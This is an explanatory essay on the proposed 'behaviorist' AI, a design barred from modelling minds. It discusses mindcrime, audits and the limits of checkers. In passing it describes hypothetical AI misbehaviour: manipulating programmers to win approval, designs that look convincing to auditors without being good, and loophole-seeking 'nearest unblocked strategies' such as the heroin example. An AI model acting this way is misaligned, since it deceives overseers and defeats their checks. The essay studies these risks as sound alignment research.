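# Self-modelling and modelling other AI agents under a ban on reasoning about minds

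## The proposal to build an AI that does not model minds

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay safe as they become more capable. In some proposals, the designers leave out an ability that would make a powerful system dangerous and hope the system is still useful without it. One such proposal is the behaviourist AI, whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an allowed class of models permits. Such a system could be extremely good at chemistry, materials and machine design, but only able to predict crudely what the person giving it instructions is thinking.

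Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals without waiting for orders. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. An allowed model of an operator might record that they press the stop button when a warning light comes on, but nothing about what they believe or fear.

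According to Yudkowsky, a behaviourist AI would still need most of the other work on safe task-following systems, including corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. But the restriction (the ban, from here on) might make that work significantly easier, and the AI could still do a few things important enough to change the world's situation. Yudkowsky knew of few other restrictions that make an AI safer to build without also making it useless.

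### What the ban is for

Two of the ban's aims concern mindcrime, Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations. LessWrong, a forum and wiki for alignment research, includes the standard example in its definition: an AI predicts human behaviour by simulating people in such detail that the simulations are conscious. The AI puts them through the scenarios it is testing and then discards them. Because the harm occurs inside the system, isolating the AI from the outside world would not prevent it. The harm can also arise from ordinary tasks. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of reading the directions on a toaster oven, where it helps to work out what the writer meant.

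Yudkowsky lists five aims for the ban:

1. to avoid mindcrime when the system models humans;
2. to keep the system from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations;
3. to prevent it from manipulating its programmers;
4. to avoid mindcrime in its internal processes;
5. to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible.

Without a good psychological model of its programmers, a system mostly can't manipulate them by working out which words would get them to approve a plan. A distant superintelligence, a hypothetical powerful AI elsewhere in the universe, might simulate our system or try to influence it, but it would have few ways to influence it if our system never thinks about such things. Mindcrime in internal processes need not involve humans. The most efficient program for allocating memory on a computing cluster might turn out to be a reflective agent with a model of itself,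 or the system might run and delete conscious models of its own possible future versions. A system that cannot study how minds work will also find it harder to improve itself by designing a better mind.

### Two designs

Yudkowsky describes two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI has a clean design and may even rewrite itself, but it monitors its modelling problems for any that might turn into predicting a mind. It moves those problems to the allowed class, where it answers them with a simple model or not at all.

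The detection has to work every time, including when the system models one of the many things on Earth that people only partly affect. The system would probably also need a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person, and it has to clear enough useful programs for the AI to do its work. Yudkowsky had proposed such tests in an earlier essay, *Nonperson Predicates*, as a way to rule out hypotheses that are themselves people. The behaviourist AI needs one screen for its hypotheses about the world and another for its own subprograms and self-modifications. These safeguards must also keep working after the AI rewrites itself. In *Epistemic exclusion*, the entry on limits that make an AI not model some part of reality, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that nobody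 had investigated how to ensure this.

The other design uses less machinery and more supervision. Its builders use algorithms they understand and shape its abilities by hand so that it has little capacity for modelling humans or distant superintelligences, and the system does not improve itself. Its power might come from scale, and Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes how it might run on a very large computing cluster under continuous human watch. If people must approve each new subject the system models, they can refuse to let it model its programmers' psychology. But the checking could be too much work if, as Yudkowsky imagines, the system tries to open a new human-modelling domain once per second and someone has to check each one by hand. The system might also build human models where its monitors are not looking, for instance inside an agent it creates.

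In the first design, Yudkowsky allows a possible exemption for the programmers. The AI might have a somewhat richer model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them.

### Whose minds?

The first version of the entry in LessWrong's revision history describes a "Butlerian genie", after the commandment in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against making "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". The next version changed the name to "mindblind genie", and it later became "behaviorist genie", which Yudkowsky was using by the end of December 2015.

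The definition changed along with the name. The Butlerian wording already covers human minds "or possibly its own mind", so it included self-models early on. But it sets only a vague limit, that the AI must not model these minds "overly well". Later versions replace this with an "allowed cap" on detail and finally with a whitelisted class of models, and the restriction applies to "minds" in general. The stated danger also changes, from a detailed model of "human minds or itself" to one of "human minds or AI minds".

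Yudkowsky never settled the scope. The finished definition covers all minds, while the summary on Arbital still refers to human minds, with the AI's own mind as a "possibly" in brackets. *Epistemic exclusion* mentions only human minds. Years later Yudkowsky included the principle in a list of rules for a limited AI in a work of fiction, and *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* contains his description of writing the list. The rule, which *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces, is that the machine "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". The word "other" covers rival AIs and distant superintelligences, but apparently not the machine's own mind.

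### The narrower case against human models

Other researchers have argued for leaving out models of humans but have said little about artificial minds. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make this case most fully in *Thoughts on Human Models*, and their main argument is about auditing. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders first test it on invented city data and find its designs sensible and well supported. How much should that reassure them?

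If an AI that designs a transit system has no model of humans, its builders can learn quite a lot from a human audit of the design. The AI knows about transit and nothing about what impresses people, so a design that looks good to a human judge probably looks good because it is good. An AI that models humans can also win approval by producing whatever people find convincing. Where good designs and convincing designs differ, the builders can no longer tell from the audit which kind they have. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score shows less about what the student knows. In their terms, human models raise the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement meant to check them.

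They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Builders who reject bad-looking designs and debug until the designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. This selection pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than inside the system's own search.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that bugs do more damage in a system that knows what people want. A programming error that flips the sign of the objective is less harmful if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human welfare. They also mention mindcrime and the risk that a system built to predict agents ends up containing agents, though they think modelling humans increases the second risk only slightly.

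Most of this gives no reason to ban models of AIs. The audit argument is a partial exception because it depends on who does the auditing. If other AI systems check the transit design, a detailed model of those systems spoils the check just as a model of a human judge would.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a related plan called STEM AI. Developers train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what a network is computing, to confirm that it thinks about nothing outside its sandbox. The motive is again to avoid human models, but the check also rules out thinking about rival AIs, since they are outside the sandbox.

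Garrabrant returned to the subject in 2021, in a public conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and gave a different main reason for avoiding human models. People who inspect a system's internals might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. Garrabrant saw no such hope of distinguishing a system that models humans to help them from one that models humans to manipulate them. Inspectors would therefore have some chance of detecting violations of a ban on all human models.

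Shah objects that banning human models would rule out too much oversight. In many alignment methods, people judge how a system reasons as well as what it answers, and a system that learns from these judgements also learns about the people who make them. Garrabrant pressed this underlying point, which Shah later said had been new to him. In Shah's illustrative numbers, feedback on reasoning might multiply a physics system's information about humans by ten, but add about one per cent to a sales system's. If that is even roughly right, the conflict is worst in the technical fields where a behaviourist AI is supposed to work.

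Shah and Garrabrant both thought the route without human models was unlikely to succeed, but they differed on the odds. Shah thought a plan built on human feedback was at least a hundred times more likely to work. Shah also expected the safety benefit of avoiding human models to fade, because a far more capable system with goals would seek resources and learn about people as it studied the world to get them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a system without human models forever, but was not satisfied with any existing plan and wanted work on both approaches.

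### What a ban on human models would leave open

Yudkowsky's five aims do not all concern the same kinds of mind. In the table, "at stake" means that modelling that kind of mind in detail could defeat the aim. Successors are later or redesigned versions of the system, or AIs it builds to continue its work.

| Aim | Humans | The system itself | Successors | Other AIs, rival or distant | Under a humans-only ban |
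|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mindcrime in models of humans | At stake | – | – | – | Served |
| No modelling of distant superintelligences | – | – | – | At stake | Unserved |
| No manipulation of programmers | At stake | – | – | – | Served, unless models of other minds carry knowledge of people |
| No mindcrime in internal processes | – | At stake | At stake | At stake | Unserved |
| Self-improvement less accessible | – | At stake | At stake | Partly at stake | Unserved |

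Some cells are judgement calls. A model of a rival AI could be conscious, so internal mindcrime has a mark in that column. Self-improvement gets a "partly" because knowing how another AI works is useful for building a better version of oneself.

A ban on modelling only human minds therefore leaves three of the five aims unserved. A ban on modelling any mind covers all five, but it also restricts the models that a system would most naturally use to plan its own later steps, judge a design for its successor, or deal with a rival. The main question about the proposal is whether the system can do those things with cruder models. A second question is whether the two aims marked "served" would really still be served if the ban were lifted for artificial minds, given the condition attached to one of them.

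The importance of limiting self-models depends somewhat on the AI's design. Builders who use known algorithms and forbid self-modification have already dealt with much of the last row by other means, and their monitors can refuse to approve distant superintelligences as a subject. Mindcrime in internal processes is harder to rule out, because builders can know an algorithm without knowing whether it is conscious. The case for limiting self-models is therefore strongest for an AI that rewrites itself, although self-models are also most useful to that kind of AI.

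### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented below Yudkowsky's entry that the idea was too improbable to deserve attention while more urgent problems remained, and gave two reasons.

The first is the loss of usefulness. Christiano would find it "shocking" if people accepted such a large handicap for safety. They would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, were very well coordinated.

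In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how much this restriction would handicap an AI. Christiano doubted that an AI can carry out instructions at all without predicting its user about as well as it does everything else, and pointed out that a system which cannot predict its users has to keep asking them. He preferred a variant that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its guess of what the human would have answered. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without any idea of what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. It would need to avoid side effects in general and report the large ones it expects, which is hard but plausibly much easier than predicting human judgement. Yudkowsky (2015) also objected that Christiano's variant is as safe as the original only "so long as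 nothing goes wrong". For example, people might behave differently when they have not really seen the last 99 questions that the system simulated them answering.

Christiano looks right about what developers would choose. The strongest general systems today learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant had singled out human text and video as training data likely to produce human models. But a useful behaviourist AI may still be possible. Shah accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does excellent science without modelling people, but would have bet against getting general scientific reasoning that way. A coordinated group with one technical job to do might not need general reasoning. Yudkowsky had roughly this situation in mind, and Christiano considered a similar one very improbable.

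Christiano's other, more fundamental objection is that it is hard to imagine a state of knowledge in which people can more or less control an AI but get into trouble once it starts thinking about people. Such trouble would be "a super scary bug", a sign that something is badly wrong and will cause harm one way or another. The ban would hide that sign without fixing the problem.

This objection seems largely correct when the ban is meant to prevent manipulation. A system that would deceive its programmers if it understood them has the wrong aims, and keeping it ignorant is a poor substitute for correcting those aims. The best reply is that builders may not know whether they have corrected them. Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the intended one to be safe too, because the first system will probably contain mistakes, and a flawed system that knows little about people has fewer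 ways to exploit them. Yudkowsky also never proposed the ban as a replacement for corrigibility.

Modelling a hostile mind is different because the danger can come from the mind being modelled. In the fictional list of rules, Yudkowsky notes that an accurate model of an AI that resists correction must itself break the rules of correction. Even if the system running the model has good aims, something in the model could affect things outside it.

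An AI could also commit mindcrime without any bad motive. Christiano answered that a sophisticated AI would have preferences about its own reasoning. Even a rough understanding of what people value would be enough for it to see that they would object to a literal simulation of a person, and it could ask about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky called this a chicken-and-egg problem. To learn which computations count as people, the AI needs a deep understanding of human views on consciousness, and it may have to run conscious models of humans to get it. Neither persuaded the other, and nobody knows how much understanding an AI needs to tell which computations are people. If Yudkowsky is right, even a well-motivated AI needs some limit on its models before it can tell which ones are safe to run, including models of itself and its successors.

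## What counts as a model of a mind

Builders who want to limit an AI's models of minds have to decide what counts as one. Arbital's definition of a behaviourist AI doesn't specify this, and its limit on detail only makes sense if builders can rank models of an agent by how much of the agent's mind they contain.

### A ladder of models

Suppose an AI runs a town's electricity grid and has to predict whether a factory's AI purchasing agent will buy power at noon tomorrow. It could do this in at least five ways.

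| Kind of model | The prediction | What it represents inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Table of past behaviour | The agent bought at noon on 40 of the last 50 weekdays, so it will probably buy | Nothing |
| Fitted statistics | A curve fitted to past purchases gives an 85% chance of buying at tomorrow's price and temperature | Nothing |
| Aim, pursued well | The agent keeps the factory running as cheaply as it can, and noon is the cheapest hour, so it will buy | A goal |
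| Explicit beliefs and reasoning | The agent wrongly expects a lower price at three o'clock, so it will wait | A goal, some beliefs and the steps between them |
| Running simulation | A copy of the agent, run on tomorrow's data, waits | Everything in the copy |

The table and the fitted statistics are behavioural models, which link circumstances to actions. The other three are mind models. The allowed class doesn't have to match this division exactly. For example, builders might let the grid AI assume that purchasing agents prefer low prices, but forbid it to represent what any of them expects.

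The more accurate a predictor has to be, the more detailed its model has to be. Arbital compares this to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, while an engineer's model has to work out how air flows over the wings. As the predictions get finer, the computation looks more and more like a simulated flight. Making finer predictions about a person leads towards mindcrime in the same way.

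Conscious simulations are a worry mainly near the top of the ladder, but manipulation can start at the bottom. A table of which phrasings led a programmer to approve a plan might be enough for an AI to win more approvals, even though it contains nothing about what the programmer thinks. A ban that allowed every behavioural model would therefore leave programmers open to manipulation, so builders would also have to limit which behaviour the AI may record.

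### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to explain them:

- From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for anything, and it is the only stance that predicts breakdowns, but for a computer the labour would be enormous.
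- From the design stance, one works from what the program is built to do. The prediction fails if the machine malfunctions.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent with goals and information, and asks what its best move would be. The prediction fails if the design has flaws.

The best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best by treating them as rational players.

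The table and the fitted statistics come closest to the design stance. Dennett wrote that when a person behaves too erratically to be predicted as rational, observers with enough evidence about the person's response patterns can fall back on a kind of design stance. Moving from statistics to aims adds the assumption that the purchasing agent is rational. This lets the grid AI predict what the agent will do under a tariff that has never existed, which a table cannot do.

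Adding explicit beliefs to an aim model stays within the intentional stance but takes more work. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a default rule, which is to assume that the agent believes the truths that matter to its aims and that its experience has made available. Under this rule, most of the beliefs in an aim model follow from knowledge of the agent's situation. To attribute a false belief, the predictor must also explain how the agent came to hold it. The detailed mind-modelling that the ban is meant to stop starts roughly here, where the predictor must represent how this particular agent differs from a well-informed one.

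Running a simulation of an agent does not require the intentional stance, because the simulation executes the agent's mechanism without anyone having to attribute beliefs to it. Dennett considered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle without treating traders as believers. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements, all of which have the same effect on the market.

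A ban worded as a rule against attributing beliefs would permit the Martians' model, even though a particle-by-particle copy of a trader is about the worst case for mindcrime. The definition of a mind model therefore has to cover running something like an agent's reasoning as well as representing it.

Dennett also thought that any being that observes, theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance towards itself. If so, a behaviourist AI would need at least an aim model of itself, so the class of allowed models would have to include one.

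### Five hard cases

An observer can attribute beliefs to almost anything. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description fits but predicts nothing the audience didn't already know. Dennett holds that observers are free to choose whether to take this stance, but that whether it improves their predictions is an objective fact.

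Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A "device" description maps a system's past inputs and outputs directly to its next output. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes the system usually takes the best action towards it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

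Here each M is the probability that one family of descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Some paths looked more like a device reacting to whatever was in front of it, and others more like an agent heading for a balloon. An agent that occasionally changed its goal could still be classified as an agent.

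A thermostat is a borderline case. As Orseau and colleagues explain, describing its mechanism ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") is about as short as describing its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that wants and beliefs are worth mentioning when they unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains, as when an animal looks for food in many different ways. A thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett adds that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are barely about heat. Allowing descriptions of such minimal aims would not weaken the ban.

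A chess engine is much easier to describe by its aim than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win at go" is short and useful. To predict a specific move from that aim, however, the predictor has to find a good move itself, and Dennett noted that a weaker player will often fail. This calculation is about the game rather than the engine's thoughts, so a sensible ban would permit it. The predictor starts to build a richer model of a mind when it represents what the engine tends to overlook.

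A market price depends on what thousands of people believe, but a forecaster can fit a curve to past prices without representing any of those beliefs. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance cannot predict exactly what a trader will buy, though it can support a confident bet that a certain trader won't buy utilities today. The curve is probably good enough on an ordinary day, but after a surprise central bank announcement, a forecaster would do better to ask what traders had expected to hear, which means using a mind model.

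A forecast of electricity use at a data centre that runs AI agents can become a model of the agents' minds, even though its subject is still electricity. Hour of the day and outside temperature may explain most of the use. If the agents start their largest jobs whenever power is cheap, a curve of load against price would capture that habit and still be a behavioural model. But a forecaster trying to remove the last few per cent of error might reconstruct the queue of jobs, then the agents' plans, and finally run copies of the agents.

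Guessing what the writer meant makes a toaster's instructions easier to follow, but a behaviourist AI can examine the toaster instead. If the lever closes a circuit and the dial sets a timer, the AI can work out how to make toast without modelling the writer. This works because the instructions are about a physical object. It wouldn't work for a note that reads "please do it the way I like it", because following that note depends on knowing the writer's preferences.

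In all five cases, the same subject can belong on several rungs, so builders can't define the boundary by listing forbidden topics. Nor can the AI refuse every subject that people partly affect, since that would rule out prices, electricity use and toasters. Instead, it usually has to switch to a permitted kind of model.

There may be no clear criterion for when to switch from explaining a system mechanically to explaining it in terms of goals and beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats talk of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective on behaviour that also has a mechanical explanation, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle. Builders could adopt a cautious convention of treating doubtful cases as agents, since treating a thermostat as an agent has little downside.

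### The basement and the number 333

The ban is one case of epistemic exclusion, and Yudkowsky uses two examples to show how hard it is to keep any part of reality out of an AI's models.

One example is an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is inside your basement, which it neither knows nor wants to know. But the basement affects other things. A freezer in it raises the electricity bill, and a flood brings a plumber. An AI trained to predict bills and plumbers would do better with an internal quantity that varies with the basement's contents. Yudkowsky expects many naive designs to end up with something that "played the same role" as a model of the basement without technically being one.

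The other example is a hypothetical excellent mathematician built never to know or care whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9. The mathematician would have to forget this rule whenever it saw 333. It would also have to be careful when multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333, which means 3 is a factor. In the basement example, builders could hide some of the evidence, but here the forbidden fact follows from rules that the mathematician needs everywhere else.

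Minds are more like the basement, but with far more connections. The grid AI might obey a ban on modelling the purchasing agent's beliefs and still learn a hidden variable, perhaps labelled "regional demand factor 7", that goes up whenever the agent expects a shortage. This can happen without any part of the system intending it, because training rewards accuracy and the variable improves it.

Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". When builders forbid the option that a search ranks highest, the search tends to settle on the most similar option that the prohibition misses. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI that maximises human happiness and plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the list of banned drugs, then to paying humans to administer heroin. According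 to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the substitutes are so close because the forbidden behaviour probably scored well on the original objective, and similar behaviours share whatever made it score well.

Arbital gives three conditions for the pattern: the system must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the near-equivalents, and the builders must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses does not meet them, because builders who ban a program from playing in the centre can check that no other square is equivalent to the centre. Nobody can check every possible model of a person. Arbital warns that the next-best way of modelling humans is unusually likely to be a strange loophole that contains a conscious mind in a form nobody imagined. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures*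 also lists modelling humans in maximum detail among the things an AI with almost any goal has reason to do.

Christiano agreed with the basic argument but thought a design that maximises something and then subtracts a few bad solutions looks "totally doomed" anyway, so reasonable people won't build it. That reply is fair for goals but helps less with prediction, because predictive models normally come from a search for accuracy, and builders can't simply drop that objective. They can limit how much accuracy they aim for, so that the grid AI would treat part of its error about the purchasing agent as noise and stop trying to reduce it. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he notes that most practical exclusions need only be good enough, and don't require perfect ignorance of the excluded thing together with perfect knowledge of everything else.

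### Whether success among other agents requires a model of them

If an AI cannot succeed among other agents without modelling their minds, limiting the accuracy of those models would also limit the AI's usefulness. The most relevant formal result concerns world models. Researchers use this term for many things, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), one can even view a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as implicitly containing a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues stated that idea precisely and proved a version of it.

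In their setting a world model is a set of estimated probabilities. For each state of the environment and each action, it gives the chance P of moving to each other state. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the probabilities never change over time;
- the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random;
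- the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences;
- on each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ measures how far it falls short.

Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error no larger than

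|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent handles goals of up to 101 subgoals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, its policy determines the probability of a transition that happens half the time to within √(0.5/50) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. Longer goals or better performance tighten this bound.

The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. With its first move, the robot bets either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. At r = 2, "at most" has a 38% chance, so a competent robot bets on "more". At r = 3, "at most" has a 65% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees only the first moves can tell from the switch that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten, even if the robot's builders never gave it a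 model of the door. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. They point out that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it.

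The grid AI's environment could also include the purchasing agent. If the agent's purchases depend only on the hour, the price and the temperature, and show up in the next state, they are part of the transition probabilities, like the sticky door. If the grid AI is competent enough at long goals, its policy must encode how often the agent buys in each circumstance.

So under these assumptions, success implies a model of others' choices, but only a behavioural one. Two purchasing agents that reason completely differently but make identical purchases would give the same probabilities, so the theorem does not require a model that distinguishes them. This is good news for the ban, but a behavioural model is only the minimum, and a trained system might still reach the right probabilities by modelling minds.

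The assumption most likely to fail is that the probabilities stay fixed, because other agents learn and respond to what the AI does. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that partners change what happens next in ways that simple prediction treats as noise, and proposes adding an explicit model of the other agents. *MetaMind* (2026) goes further and argues that reliable prediction among several agents "requires cognitive inference over latent goals and beliefs". This contradicts what a behaviourist AI has to assume, though it is a reason for an engineering choice, not a theorem, and a lot depends on how reliable the predictions have to be.

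Counting the other agent's memory as part of the state would restore fixed probabilities, but the grid AI cannot see that memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The policy still encodes the hidden probabilities if the goals refer to the hidden states, but Cifuentes notes that even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it can observe.

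This suggests giving a behaviourist AI goals about things it can observe rather than about the hidden states of other minds. For example, "Sell the factory 50 megawatt-hours" is about something observable, whereas "Make the purchasing agent trust the grid" is about a hidden state. An AI that reliably achieved goals of the second kind would probably need to know how such states change.

A behavioural model may also fail to predict what an agent will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. An observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and that it understands the effects of both treatments in its current environment, and has complete data on those effects. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models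 fit the old data perfectly. Under one, the AI would expect A to work for four patients in five and B for one in five. Under the other, it would expect A to work for two in five and B for four in five, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out certain choices by an agent under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common in the data. Predicting more than this takes further assumptions about how the agent works inside, because, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues, a model that generalises well has to mirror the process that produces the behaviour. A behaviourist AI should therefore be best at predicting agents that keep doing what they have done before, and worst at predicting agents in circumstances nobody has recorded.

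### Why no general test can sort the programs

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect checker that would reject models of minds and let the AI use any other model. When a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

To prove this, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program predicts what a certain person, Fred, will do. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then predicts what Fred will do. The new program makes this prediction if and only if Q stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

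Strictly, the theorem covers what a program outputs and not how it computes that output, so it doesn't distinguish a table about Fred from a simulation of Fred. But the same construction works for the computation itself. Changing "then predicts Fred" to "then runs a simulation of Fred" shows that a checker that could always determine whether a program would ever run such a simulation would also solve the halting problem.

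A time limit removes the logical obstacle, because if every program must stop within an hour, the checker can run it for that long and watch what it does. But this check requires running the program, even if it turns out to be a conscious simulation.

A restricted allowed class avoids the problem because its checker doesn't have to judge every program. It only checks a model's form and rejects anything that isn't on the list. Suppose the list contains only tables with at most 10,000 rows and formulas that add up at most 50 weighted inputs. It is easy to check whether a model fits either description, and every model that fits does a small, known amount of computation and then stops. None of them is large enough to simulate Fred. The checker will reject many harmless models, but we can be certain that the ones it accepts are safe. Arbital recommends approved lists over forbidden ones for the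 same reason.

The procedure that builds the model needs the same limits. An AI could fill in a 10,000-row table by running a detailed simulation of Fred 10,000 times. The finished table would satisfy the limits, even though the AI had done what the ban was meant to prevent.

The harder problem is that a behaviourist AI cannot use such small models for everything. It needs rich, general models of materials and machines, and a sufficiently general model class can contain agents. Orseau and colleagues note that if "devices" include all computable programs, they also include an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description. Arbital similarly argues that nobody can declare gravitational models safe once and for all if a big enough gravitational system could encode a computer that could encode people.

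The allowed class therefore determines which models of agents the AI may use, but not when it is modelling an agent. Builders could tag the known agents in the AI's causal model in advance, or screen its other computations with a test for personhood. Tagging the factory's purchasing agent would be easy, but tagging the agents inside the data centre would be harder because the grid AI may represent them only as a bump in the load curve.

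## What a system can know about itself without modelling its own mind

The AI that runs a town's electricity grid has to predict its own actions as well as those of other agents. Its computers use some of the power it manages, and any plan for tomorrow depends on what it will do at each step. Much of what the AI needs to know about itself isn't knowledge of a mind, so a ban on mind models doesn't rule out all self-prediction.

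### Five kinds of self-knowledge

| Kind | What the grid AI might know | What it is needed for | Does the ban touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person description | A computer at the north substation runs the grid software and overheats above 35°C | Maintaining the hardware | Only where it describes how the software reasons |
| Self-location | That computer is the one I run on | Seeing why damage to the hardware matters | No |
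| Track record | My remote restarts worked 46 times out of 50 | Knowing when to ask for help | No |
| Predictions of later choices | At noon I will sell the power I stored overnight | Planning in several steps | Depends on how the AI makes the prediction |
| Model of its own reasoning | I underestimated demand because I treated the holiday as a working day | Debugging and self-improvement | Yes |

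A complete description of a machine can still leave out self-location, which is the AI's knowledge that it is the machine described. Someone watching a shop's security screen might notice a customer whose bag is hanging open, then realise that they are the customer and close the bag, even though the picture hasn't changed. Self-location adds no detail to the model of any mind, so a limit on detail can't exclude it, but it changes what the AI can do with everything else it knows about that machine.

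An AI can predict its later choices using almost any model on the ladder. If the grid AI writes down a schedule and always follows it, it can predict its choice at noon by reading the schedule. It could also assume that it will do whatever is cheapest at noon, which is an aim model. Or it could run its whole decision procedure now on imagined noon prices, which is a simulation of itself. Chess programs do something like this whenever they search ahead, and nobody thinks the search creates a mind. Mindcrime is a worry only if the procedure is rich enough to be conscious, in which case it is a worry every time the AI runs the simulation.

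The ban hinders debugging most. The grid AI could still notice from its records that its forecasts fail on public holidays, and add a correction without knowing why they fail. To find the faulty step, it would need a model of how it makes forecasts, which a strict ban forbids, so human engineers would have to find it instead.

An AI that learns from its own actions probably needs some self-knowledge. If a battery empties, the grid AI should draw different conclusions depending on whether it ordered the discharge or the battery leaked. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, proves that if an agent can do better by distinguishing events it caused from otherwise identical-looking events it only observed, its internal state must encode a tag that separates them. This is true almost by definition, but it means the grid AI needs at least this tag. The tag can be a single bit, and it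 contains no information about how the AI reasons.

### Deciding from a track record

An AI can use its track record to make some decisions that seem to require introspection. Suppose a power line trips and the grid AI can either try to restart it remotely or call an engineer. The engineer always succeeds and costs £2,000. A successful remote restart costs nothing, but a failed one damages equipment worth £20,000. If p is the chance that the restart works, trying it costs (1 − p) × £20,000 on average, so the AI should try only if p is above 90%.

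The AI's restarts have worked 46 times out of 50, or 92%. Trying costs £1,600 on average, which beats calling the engineer. But the record also lists the weather:

- In dry weather, 38 of 39 restarts worked (97%), so trying costs about £500.
- In storms, 8 of 11 worked (73%), so trying costs about £5,500.

The AI should therefore restart lines itself in dry weather and call the engineer in storms. It doesn't need to know why it does badly in storms.

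With a new type of switch, the AI has no record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard fix, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. With no attempts, the estimated chance of success is 1/2, so the AI calls the engineer. After eight successes in a row it is 9/10, the break-even point, and after a ninth it is 10/11, so the AI can start working alone. Engineers would have to supervise those first nine attempts, because otherwise the AI would call for help every time and never build up a record.

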